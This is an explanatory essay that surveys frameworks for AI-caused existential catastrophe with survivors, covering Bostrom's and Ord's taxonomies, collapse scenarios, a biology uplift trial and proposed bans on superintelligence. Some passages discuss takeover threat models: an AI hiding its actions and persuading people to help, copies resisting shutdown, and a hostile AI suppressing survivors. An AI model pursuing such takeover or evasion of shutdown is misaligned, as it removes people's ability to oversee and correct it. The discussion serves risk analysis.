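# How AI could cause an existential catastrophe without human extinction

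## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and where AI was first placed

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends intelligent life originating on Earth, or that permanently and drastically destroys its potential. "Potential" means the range of good futures still open to humanity and its descendants. Extinction is the plainest example, since it ends all of those futures at once. Philosophers who work on the subject also count outcomes in which people survive, perhaps for millions of years, but permanently lose nearly all of those futures. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been on their lists of possible causes since 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term.

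People often confuse existential catastrophe with two related ideas, global catastrophe and extinction. A global catastrophe is anything that seriously damages human well-being across the world, and most of those people worry about would not be existential. A pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave the survivors able to rebuild. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, but Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that people often say "existential risk" when they mean the risk of extinction. Scholars do this too. The review article *Extinction of the human species* includes irrecoverable collapse and dystopia in its definition of existential risk, then covers only extinction and uses the two terms interchangeably. That is reasonable in a review about extinction, but using the terms this way when discussing AI would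 leave out every existential catastrophe that humans survive.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) first classified risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope is personal if it threatens one person, local if it threatens a group, and global if it threatens all of humankind and its successors. Its intensity is either endurable or terminal. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

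Bostrom called an outcome "terminal" if it either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. His examples include a life sentence in prison and permanent enslavement. Both leave the victim alive, so the idea of existential catastrophe included catastrophes with survivors from the beginning.

Following the grid, he defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible, but it would fall outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover. A worldwide dark age would also fall outside it if it were temporary.

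Bostrom then sorted the outcomes into four classes. In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. In a *crunch*, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, Bostrom's word for a society of beings with intellects, bodies and lifespans that technology has enhanced far beyond those of present humans. In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arises but achieves only an extremely narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then changes, gradually and irrevocably, until little or nothing that people value remains.

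The crunch is the class most likely to surprise a newcomer. It includes a Stone Age remnant of humanity that never rebuilds, but also a world that never reaches posthumanity because the engineering is too hard, however pleasant life there may be. Someone who sees no great loss in humans staying as they are won't consider the second case a disaster.

### Where AI went in 2002

AI turns up in three of the four classes, and in a footnote to the remaining one.

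Among the bangs, Bostrom listed a "badly programmed superintelligence". The makers of the first machine far more intelligent than humans might mistakenly give it the wrong goals, and its intelligence might give it the power to annihilate humankind. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put this one fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down.

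Among the shrieks, he listed a "flawed superintelligence" that takes over and carries out faulty goals. The programming mistake is the same as in the bang, and only the resulting world is different. The shrieks also include repressive global regimes, in which AI is a tool. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could choose its goals, and the posthuman world might then reflect only that group's peculiar values. In a similar case, the "transcending upload", a human mind copied onto a computer improves itself until it has surpassed everyone else, then stops others from following.

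In the whimper scenario, the catastrophe comes from competition. Machine intelligences and uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than humans do. Those that spent resources on anything unproductive, including most of what people enjoy, would risk losing out to those that did not. The winners' activities might not even involve consciousness.

Bostrom's list of crunches has no separate entry for AI. In a footnote to the list's catch-all item, he considers a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. He doubted that this would count as a crunch, because the superintelligence would have to be so limited that it was not itself a form of posthumanity. Otherwise, the outcome would be a shriek. (The footnote uses the word "whimper", but its position and argument suggest that Bostrom meant "crunch".)

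The classes describe outcomes, and one technology, or even one programming error, can lead to several of them. So we can infer very little about which class a disaster falls into from the fact that AI caused it.

Bostrom judged a crunch much less likely than a bang, and advised against letting crunches dominate anyone's thinking unless technological and economic development slowed considerably. He thought shrieks had a substantial probability. He gave no calculation for either judgement, and both are more than twenty years old, so they are more useful as a record of the field's early thinking than as forecasts.

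Bostrom also acknowledged a weakness in his definition of a shriek. It includes the word "desirable", so nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without a view of what is desirable, and he declined to settle that question. Some scenarios would qualify on almost any reasonable view, while others depend on the view taken. In his example, if a large part of what makes a posthuman future desirable is that people alive today get to take part in it, then even a smooth and happy transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly everyone alive today would be dead before it came.

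### The 2013 revision

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom rebuilt the scheme around technological maturity instead of posthumanity. A civilisation reaches technological maturity when it has close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve.

The definition also changed, with the addition of two adjectives, *premature* and *desirable*. Extinction now counts only if it is premature, which excludes the death of a civilisation that has already done most of what it could. If our descendants last until the universe runs out of usable energy, and have realised a good part of their potential by then, Bostrom calls that an existential success. Where intelligent life survives, the outcome counts only if that life permanently and drastically loses its potential for desirable development. "Desirable" brings the value judgement,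 which in 2002 had been a problem for only some of the classes, into the definition itself.

There are again four classes:

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation may collapse and never recover, or level off at a plateau, or go through collapse and recovery over and over.
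- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value ever comes about, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put it right later. If the technology never goes to good use, the realisation is *unconsummated*. If things start well but are bound to decay, it is *ephemeral*.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and something ruins them afterwards. Bostrom included this class for completeness. He thought the main danger might be hostile outsiders such as extraterrestrials, and nobody alive now can do much about those.

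According to the notes, a civilisation is mature if it could easily and quickly develop the relevant technologies, whether or not it uses them. If a government could develop them all but refused to, the result would therefore be a flawed realisation rather than stagnation. A civilisation of superintelligent machines that could rapidly invent whatever was missing would also already be mature, even if the humans living alongside it were just like today's humans.

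Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation are descriptive classes, so in principle one could identify them from the facts alone. Flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a judgement about value. He does not think this makes them hopelessly vague, since nearly everyone would agree that it would be bad for a small population to scrape out a miserable existence in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers lay unused. But many AI futures are much harder to judge.

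Bostrom later reclassified some of the AI scenarios of 2002. The erosion of value by competition among machines, formerly a whimper, became an ephemeral realisation, because the divisions that drive the competition already exist when the civilisation matures. Conquest by aliens, also formerly a whimper, became subsequent ruination. Bostrom illustrated unconsummated realisation with a world in which machines replace biological intelligence but lack consciousness. Such a world could be enormously rich and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy it.

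### Ord's three outcomes

The third and simplest scheme comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord classifies catastrophes by the world they leave behind, without reference to milestones: a world without humans (*extinction*), a world without civilisation (*unrecoverable collapse*), or a world in which civilisation survives but has little or no value (*unrecoverable dystopia*). All three involve what Ord calls "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Lock-in here means that a state of the world becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time.

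In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave an example of each of the two outcomes with survivors. In one, a catastrophe ruins the environment so badly that people live as foragers forever, unable to rebuild. In the other, which he called "a world in chains", a totalitarian regime takes over the world and enslaves its people.

He further divides dystopias into three kinds by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to the entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In an *enforced* dystopia, some inhabitants want the system and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody wants the system. The entry gives a hypothetical example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which one rule requires everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and a second requires everyone to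 unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but each obeys because the others would kill a rebel. In a *desired* dystopia, most inhabitants want the system, even though their world has little value. Ord's examples, which Convergence Analysis quotes, include worlds where people never recognise some major injustice and worlds where people deliberately replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling.

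Ord counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe but gives it no class of its own. He argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then anything that locks in the present state is existential. One example he gives is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which does harm even though nobody suffers at the time. Under his scheme, such a world can only count as a dystopia, an awkward name because it might be no worse than the present.

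| Outcome | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom 2013 | Ord 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out early and suddenly | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Civilisation falls and nobody rebuilds it | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Civilisation stands but progress stops for good | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | No separate class; at best, unrecoverable dystopia |
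| Advanced technology arrives and yields little of value | Shriek | Flawed realisation (unconsummated) | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| An advanced civilisation starts well and decays | Whimper | Flawed realisation (ephemeral) or subsequent ruination | Unrecoverable dystopia, or extinction if nobody is left |

The rows match only roughly, because posthumanity and technological maturity are different milestones. If an enhanced elite halted research halfway to the limits of technology, the result would be a shriek in the 2002 scheme, because posthumanity had been reached, but a permanent stagnation in the 2013 scheme, because technological maturity never would be. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* is also classified differently. Bostrom cited it in 2002 as a crunch, a static world government that stops progress, whereas a lasting world of that sort would be one of Ord's dystopias. In *Superintelligent,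 Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), a book extract published in Nautilus, Ord cites the "shallowness" of Huxley's world to show how an attempt to align AI with human values might go wrong.

### Three questions for any AI future

Bostrom describes the size of the loss with the words "drastically" and "dismally". Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but says that most of humanity's potential must be gone, with very little remaining. Convergence Analysis would call a smaller loss a "non-existential trajectory change", which may still matter a great deal. The size of the loss depends heavily on how much was possible in the first place. Bostrom estimates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would come to at least 10¹⁶ lives. If minds can run on computers and spread through the reachable universe, his lower estimate is about 10⁵² lives, and a billion good years on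 Earth would be one part in 10³⁶ of what was possible. What to measure is also disputed. Some of the rival definitions that the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* use lost expected value instead of lost potential.

An existential catastrophe must involve a permanent loss, and the standard for permanence is strict. Bostrom regards even a delay of several million years as brief when the whole future is at stake, so a thousand-year dictatorship followed by full recovery would fall far short of that standard. Ord is slightly more lenient and allows for cases in which some remote chance of recovery remains. He also dates a catastrophe from the point of no return, which may come long before anyone feels the effects.

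Sources differ on whose potential counts. Ord writes of humanity, but Convergence Analysis reads the idea as covering humanity's descendants too, and would not call it extinction if people gave way to successors they were happy to be replaced by. In 2013 Bostrom defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, because he saw no reason to think that the boundary of a biological species tracks what is valuable. This definition could change how his example of the machine that turned the solar system into a calculator is classified. If that machine, which is intelligent and comes from Earth, counts as intelligent life, then such life has not gone extinct even though every human is dead. The outcome then looks more like a flawed realisation than a bang, the category in which Bostrom first listed it.

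## A collapse of civilisation, set off by AI, from which survivors never recover

AI could cause an unrecoverable collapse only through a chain of events: a system fails or somebody misuses it, the damage spreads despite attempts to stop it, civilisation collapses, and the survivors and all their descendants fail to rebuild. A collapse is existential only if people never recover, but most of the available evidence concerns the start of this chain.

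Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a chain like this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and ask what would normally stop it at each link. They insist that every link needs its own evidence. Evidence that a power failure can spread to the phone network does not show whether engineers could restart both, let alone whether their grandchildren could.

Civilisational collapse here means a large and persistent loss of the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that sustain today's global civilisation. A collapse is irreversible only if the survivors permanently lose the capacity to restore any viable civilisation. A world with different borders, machines and governments from ours would still count as recovered. A long delay is not enough to show that recovery is impossible, even if people are still foraging five hundred years after the collapse.

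The two authors also separate the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that it turns out to be permanent:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, given that the catastrophe has happened. Permanent disempowerment includes cases without a disaster, such as a gradual loss of human influence.

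Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that an AI-caused catastrophe has a probability of 10%, and that Q, the chance that humanity would then avoid a permanent outcome, is 80%. The catastrophe adds 2 percentage points of existential risk. Now suppose that a new safeguard prevents most of the milder catastrophes but a smaller share of the unrecoverable ones, cutting the total probability to 3.5% and the unrecoverable part from 2% to 1.5%. The world has become safer, even though Q has dropped to about 57%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against reading Q on its own for this reason.

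Public guesses about AI disaster rarely make these distinctions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines "p(doom)" as a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario. Some people who give a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Axios adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Readers can therefore learn very little about unrecoverable collapse from someone's p(doom) of 10%.

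### One blow or many

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could bring down civilisation. The *decisive* hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event does so, typically caused by one superintelligent system with the wrong goals. The system spreads into every part of the economy, and each resource it acquires helps it acquire more. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions from many different AI systems gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which nobody recovers. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a major effect.

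Ord's scheme probably covers a slow collapse, even though, as she points out, he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". He dates an existential catastrophe from the point of no return, and a slow decline can have such a point even if nobody living through it could tell when it came.

Kasirzadeh's own example takes place in 2040, in a world where AI assistants and agents run much of daily life and even refrigerators exchange data. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the harms that come together in it:

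- *Manipulation*: AI produces propaganda tailored to each person, until rational public debate becomes nearly impossible.
- *Insecurity*: criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power and communications. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens. Forged documents and messages pass for real ones.
- *Surveillance and erosion of trust*: democracies adopt the mass surveillance that dictatorships already practise, and people begin to censor themselves.
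- *Economic destabilisation*: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Proposals for a universal basic income have fallen short, partly because companies resist the taxes. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.
- *Rights infringement*: constant monitoring and discriminatory profiling weaken privacy and free expression.

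Civilisation survives all of this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that manipulation had already weakened. Riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too distrustful of one another to restore order. Small errors in automated systems grow into serious ones, and health care and communications begin to fail. Governments are too busy with emergencies at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts become larger wars.

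This scenario is persuasive mainly because the harms could make each other worse. For example, disinformation could make a blackout much harder to recover from, even though it doesn't cause blackouts on its own. A government that assesses each harm separately might conclude that each is tolerable and miss their combined effect.

Kasirzadeh's account of the trigger is less persuasive. She says that once society is fragile enough, a modest disturbance could bring it down, but her example is a simultaneous attack on the power supply of three continents, which would be an emergency for a healthy society too. A better test would compare how a fragile society and a healthy one respond to the same shock. She calls for computer simulations of how AI harms compound, which might make that comparison possible.

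The story also ends too early, in war and global dysfunction. Kasirzadeh says that recovery at that point is extremely challenging and irreversible collapse a real possibility, but she doesn't explain what would make the collapse irreversible. She answers the objection that civilisations have fallen before without unrecoverable loss by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so trouble in one region quickly reaches the others, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to think a modern collapse could be global, but it does little to show that the collapse would be permanent. COVID-19 is also an awkward example, since the world recovered from the disruption.

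### Evidence on the early links

Researchers can partly test Kasirzadeh's assumption that people with little expertise could use AI to make pathogens in laboratories. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work related to producing viruses. They assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The participants worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

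Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Even so, AI probably helped a little. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. They calculated that it had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

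The trial leaves a lot open even about this one link. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, and nobody had to join the steps into a complete project. They tested beginners, and a trained scientist might get more out of the same models by spotting their mistakes and asking better questions. The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Even if every participant had succeeded, the trial would not have shown whether an outbreak would spread, whether health services would contain it, or what would be left afterwards.

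The risk from cyberattacks is hard to judge partly because AI can help both attackers and defenders find weaknesses in a network. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the net effect depends on the abilities of each side and on how the systems are built. They worry most about speed, because people may have too little time to understand an incident if machines conduct both the attack and the defence. They also draw on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, which discusses AI agents that carry out longer series of actions with less oversight but still have trouble with complex tasks. The report also discusses how tests before release can misjudge what a system will do in real use. When a model breaks into a test network, that is evidence about AI's ability to break into networks. It is much weaker evidence about whether an attack could cut off power to a continent, and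 almost none about whether the power would stay off.

War could also start the chain. Military AI could leave commanders less time to check whether a warning is genuine. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automated systems, incomplete information and pressure on leaders to respond could then lead to war without any machine deciding to start one. Researchers can test whether language models escalate when put in charge of imaginary countries, but these simulated games can't show whether a government would let a model make that decision or whether officers would carry it out.

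Damage can spread from any of these beginnings in two ways, which call for different defences. Several services may fail together because they share a weakness, such as the same faulty software, or the failure of one service may disable others that depend on it, as when a power cut silences the phone network. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models of linked networks by Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in which failures pass back and forth between networks and the combined system is more fragile than either network alone. That result comes from models, whereas real power grids have backups and engineers. Whether those would be enough depends on whether they can still work in the conditions that caused the failure.

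The worst cascades would disrupt the response to them. If communications fail, repair crews can't coordinate, so communications stay down for longer. A country might still have its engineers, spare parts and fuel but be unable to get them to the same place.

People often suggest switching the AI off, and Sienicki and Sienicki think this would work in many cases, such as a single model on known machines. It works less well if copies are running in several countries, or if hospitals and banks depend on the system so heavily that turning it off would cause another disaster. It can also come too late, because shutting down a program that had started a war or helped to make a pathogen would not stop the war or the epidemic.

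### Would the survivors rebuild?

A collapse would probably leave survivors, and a study of human extinction explains why. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a project he led at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

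Nuclear war came closest to supporting the hypothesis. The team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team could not rule out extinction through engineered pathogens or through extreme, deliberate warming of the climate. But both would be immensely difficult to achieve, and the main obstacle to extinction by pathogen is that some communities would isolate themselves.

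Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: extinction as a goal, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep running without humans to maintain it.

The RAND team deliberately left societal collapse out of their research question, so their findings aren't evidence that collapse is unlikely. If anything, the facts that make extinction hard to cause make collapse with survivors the more likely result of a very large disaster. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to RAND's study, AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

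It is also much easier for the species to survive than for civilisation to recover. A few thousand people may be enough to have descendants, but they can't run a steelworks, so recovery depends heavily on how many people are left and where they are. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, far more than the few million thought to have been alive when farming began. One that killed 99.99% would leave about 800,000, scattered across the world in groups that might never meet.

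Even so, the case for eventual recovery is fairly strong. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world. Survivors of a modern collapse would start with domesticated crops and animals, libraries, and cities full of refined metal. They would also know that engines and antibiotics were possible, and knowing that something is possible is a large part of inventing it. And they would have a very long time. Bostrom treats a delay of several million years as brief, so by his standard one that took a hundred thousand years would still count as a recovery.

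Fuel might be the biggest obstacle to recovery. The first industrial societies grew on coal that lay close to the surface, and later ones on oil that was easy to pump. We have burned much of both. Survivors could use charcoal, water power and whatever coal remained within reach, but no society has ever industrialised mainly with these sources, so it is hard to say how much slower it would be. The shortage seems more likely to delay an industrial revolution than to prevent one for ever, but a small population could die out from disease or a volcanic eruption before it recovered.

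Most collapses, including most that AI might cause, would be global catastrophes but not existential ones. A collapse is existential only if something prevents the survivors and their descendants from ever recovering. AI might do this in a few ways that a war or a plague would not.

The most obvious reason survivors might never recover is that a hostile AI, unlike an epidemic or smoke in the sky, could go on attacking anyone who tried to rebuild. To do this it would have to meet Vermeer's fourth requirement and keep running without human help. If it depends on power stations and chip factories that people maintain, it will fail soon after they do. If it can manage without people, the outcome looks more like an AI takeover than a collapse. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a response on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that control, once lost,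 would probably stay lost, and that an AI that wanted to kill everyone would then have billions of years to do it. On that view, people living alongside a hostile and self-sufficient AI might not survive for long. A permanent collapse of this kind therefore requires an AI that is capable enough to stop people rebuilding but leaves them alive, which is a fairly narrow range of cases.

Less capable systems left over from before the collapse might still do harm. Malicious software could lie dormant in old computers and spread again whenever somebody reconnected them, and automated weapons might keep people out of useful places for a while. But machines rust, and survivors could build new computers without copying anything from the old ones. The harm seems unlikely to last more than a few generations.

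The loss of skills is a more ordinary worry, and AI doesn't have to be hostile to cause it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people who delegate important work to machines may lose the knowledge and organisation needed to do it themselves. If AI systems ran the farms, hospitals and power stations for fifty years, few people might remember how, and the instructions might sit on servers that nobody could switch on. A bad failure of those systems could then become a collapse, and the first decades after it could be much deadlier. But the loss of skills doesn't explain well why survivors would never recover, because humans once worked out how to do all this from nothing, and the survivors' descendants would have thousands of generations to do it again.

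The global connections that Kasirzadeh stresses may matter more for recovery than she suggests. When a civilisation fell in the past, others elsewhere carried on, and people could later borrow from them. If every industrial society fell in the same few years, survivors would have nobody to borrow from, and recovery would be slower and less certain. Remote or self-sufficient places might escape the worst, though, much as isolated communities would in Vermeer's pandemic.

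A final possibility is that people do recover, then build the same dangerous technology again. They might find the old research and reach advanced AI faster the second time, with no better idea of how to control it. If this kept happening, humanity would keep rebuilding without getting any further. But each recovery would also be a chance to do better, so we would have to explain why every attempt ended in collapse.

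Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that the step from severe disruption to a permanent outcome is the most uncertain part of the subject. No experiment can settle it. Recovery exercises and local disasters show whether particular backups work, but applying those lessons to the whole world requires guessing what resources would be left. It is easier to identify practical preparations, such as independent communications, stores of essential parts and people who can run vital services by hand. None of these should depend on the systems it is meant to replace.

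### How the three schemes classify it

Bostrom classified a collapse without recovery as a *crunch* in 2002 and as *permanent stagnation* in 2013, while Ord calls it an *unrecoverable collapse*.

Surviving machines could change how the collapse is classified. If an advanced AI kept developing while the remaining humans foraged, the outcome would probably count as a shriek in Bostrom's earlier scheme. In his later one, it would count as a flawed realisation once the machines reached technological maturity, provided the result had little value.

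## Permanent stagnation: a ban on advanced AI that never ends, or AI that freezes human ideas

A civilisation can also stagnate without collapsing, if its technology permanently levels off far below what is possible. AI could cause this if people feared it enough to ban it everywhere and never lift the ban, or if they relied on it so heavily that their own ideas stopped changing.

### Proposals for a ban

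The ban is the older worry, and one of the crunches Bostrom listed in 2002 was a misguided world government that stops technological progress. He imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself from rebellion. He added that progress might stop even without a world government, since it has stood still for long periods in many places.

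Most people calling for a ban on superintelligence today want something more limited than a permanent ban. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatories. One of them stressed in Asia Times that they were asking for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had called for in 2023.

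The Statement sets no end date for the ban and doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public approves. It also doesn't require the ban to end once both conditions are met, only that it not end sooner. This is normal for a one-sentence appeal, but a treaty would have to be more precise.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty by members of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They believe AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tries to bring in every other country. The coalition would prohibit anyone from training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor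 training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies have already exceeded the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models, and the draft exempts specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

Enforcement relies heavily on controlling computer chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project in other ways.

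The draft also bans some research. Scher and colleagues dislike this part, but they think the ban would fail without it. On past trends, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for ten years, a developer could do with 17 million operations what now takes a trillion. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which might be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable.

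They expect the halt to last for "potentially decades". They leave the conditions for lifting it open to negotiation, but suggest several: a field of safety research with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability before lifting it.

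All of this is still hypothetical. Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord is fairly hopeful and thinks that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. This is compatible with his view that irrevocably giving up technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, because a ban that people can lift is not irrevocable.

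### Who loses from a delay

Whether a long delay is a disaster depends largely on whose losses we count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligent medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

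(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%, a limit that depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Of course, the choice is not really between now and never. Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk, and gets this formula for the best delay:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

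Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months, and below about 19% it is best to launch at once. Below that level, another year of research saves fewer life-years than are lost to deaths during the delay.

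When Bostrom adds complications such as discounting of the future and aversion to risk, the best delay changes, but it rarely becomes very long unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He also argues that the most useful time to pause is after researchers have a system capable of general intelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months of that period.

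In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom does favour moving quickly towards the capability, but he says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In a preface to the online version, he explains that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside because the text was already so long.

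That missing analysis is the one that matters for stagnation. For people alive today, a 150-year ban is hardly different from a permanent one, because nearly all of them will die before it ends. But the difference matters greatly for humanity's long-term potential, because our descendants could still do almost everything we could have done after a 150-year ban, whereas a permanent ban might take most of that away. Bostrom notes in his paper that some of his work from 2003 showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile in the long-term view if it reduces existential risk.

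Nesov defends very long delays in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which readers were discussing in September 2025, before Bostrom's paper came out. He thinks most arguments about the right speed for AI use the wrong timescale. He expects humanity to end up with a tiny share of the universe's resources if it builds general AI soon. Humanity might get far more by waiting, and he suggests beginning the rapid growth of machine intelligence "in as little as 1,000 years". A thousand years is a millionth of the billion years that life on Earth might have left.

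One objection to a long pause on AI is that something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Nesov replies that nearly all the existential risks of the next thousand years come from humans, and that a world able to enforce a lasting pause could probably control the other risks too. This is only partly convincing. The MIRI team thinks a ban on AI training is enforceable because AI chips are rare, costly and easy to trace, but little of that is true of the equipment needed to alter a virus. A world that enforced the ban could still fail to prevent an engineered pandemic.

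Whether a long pause is wise depends heavily on the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is one in a thousand, humanity has only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and a pause that long is a terrible idea unless building AI is even more dangerous. If the risk is one in a hundred thousand, the chance is about 99%, and the pause does very little harm to the long-term future. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. In both cases, the danger is extinction during the pause rather than permanent stagnation.

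Nesov also suggests that people who want superintelligence in time to save their own lives could instead have their bodies frozen, in the hope that later medicine revives them. Few people do this, which he takes as a sign that few are serious about the argument. But someone could reasonably believe that AI will cure ageing and still doubt that anyone can revive a frozen brain, as one commenter on the essay did.

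### How a pause could become permanent

A permanent ban could happen even if nobody wants one. One danger of a pause that Bostrom lists is that it "calcifies into a de facto permaban", and he describes two ways this could happen.

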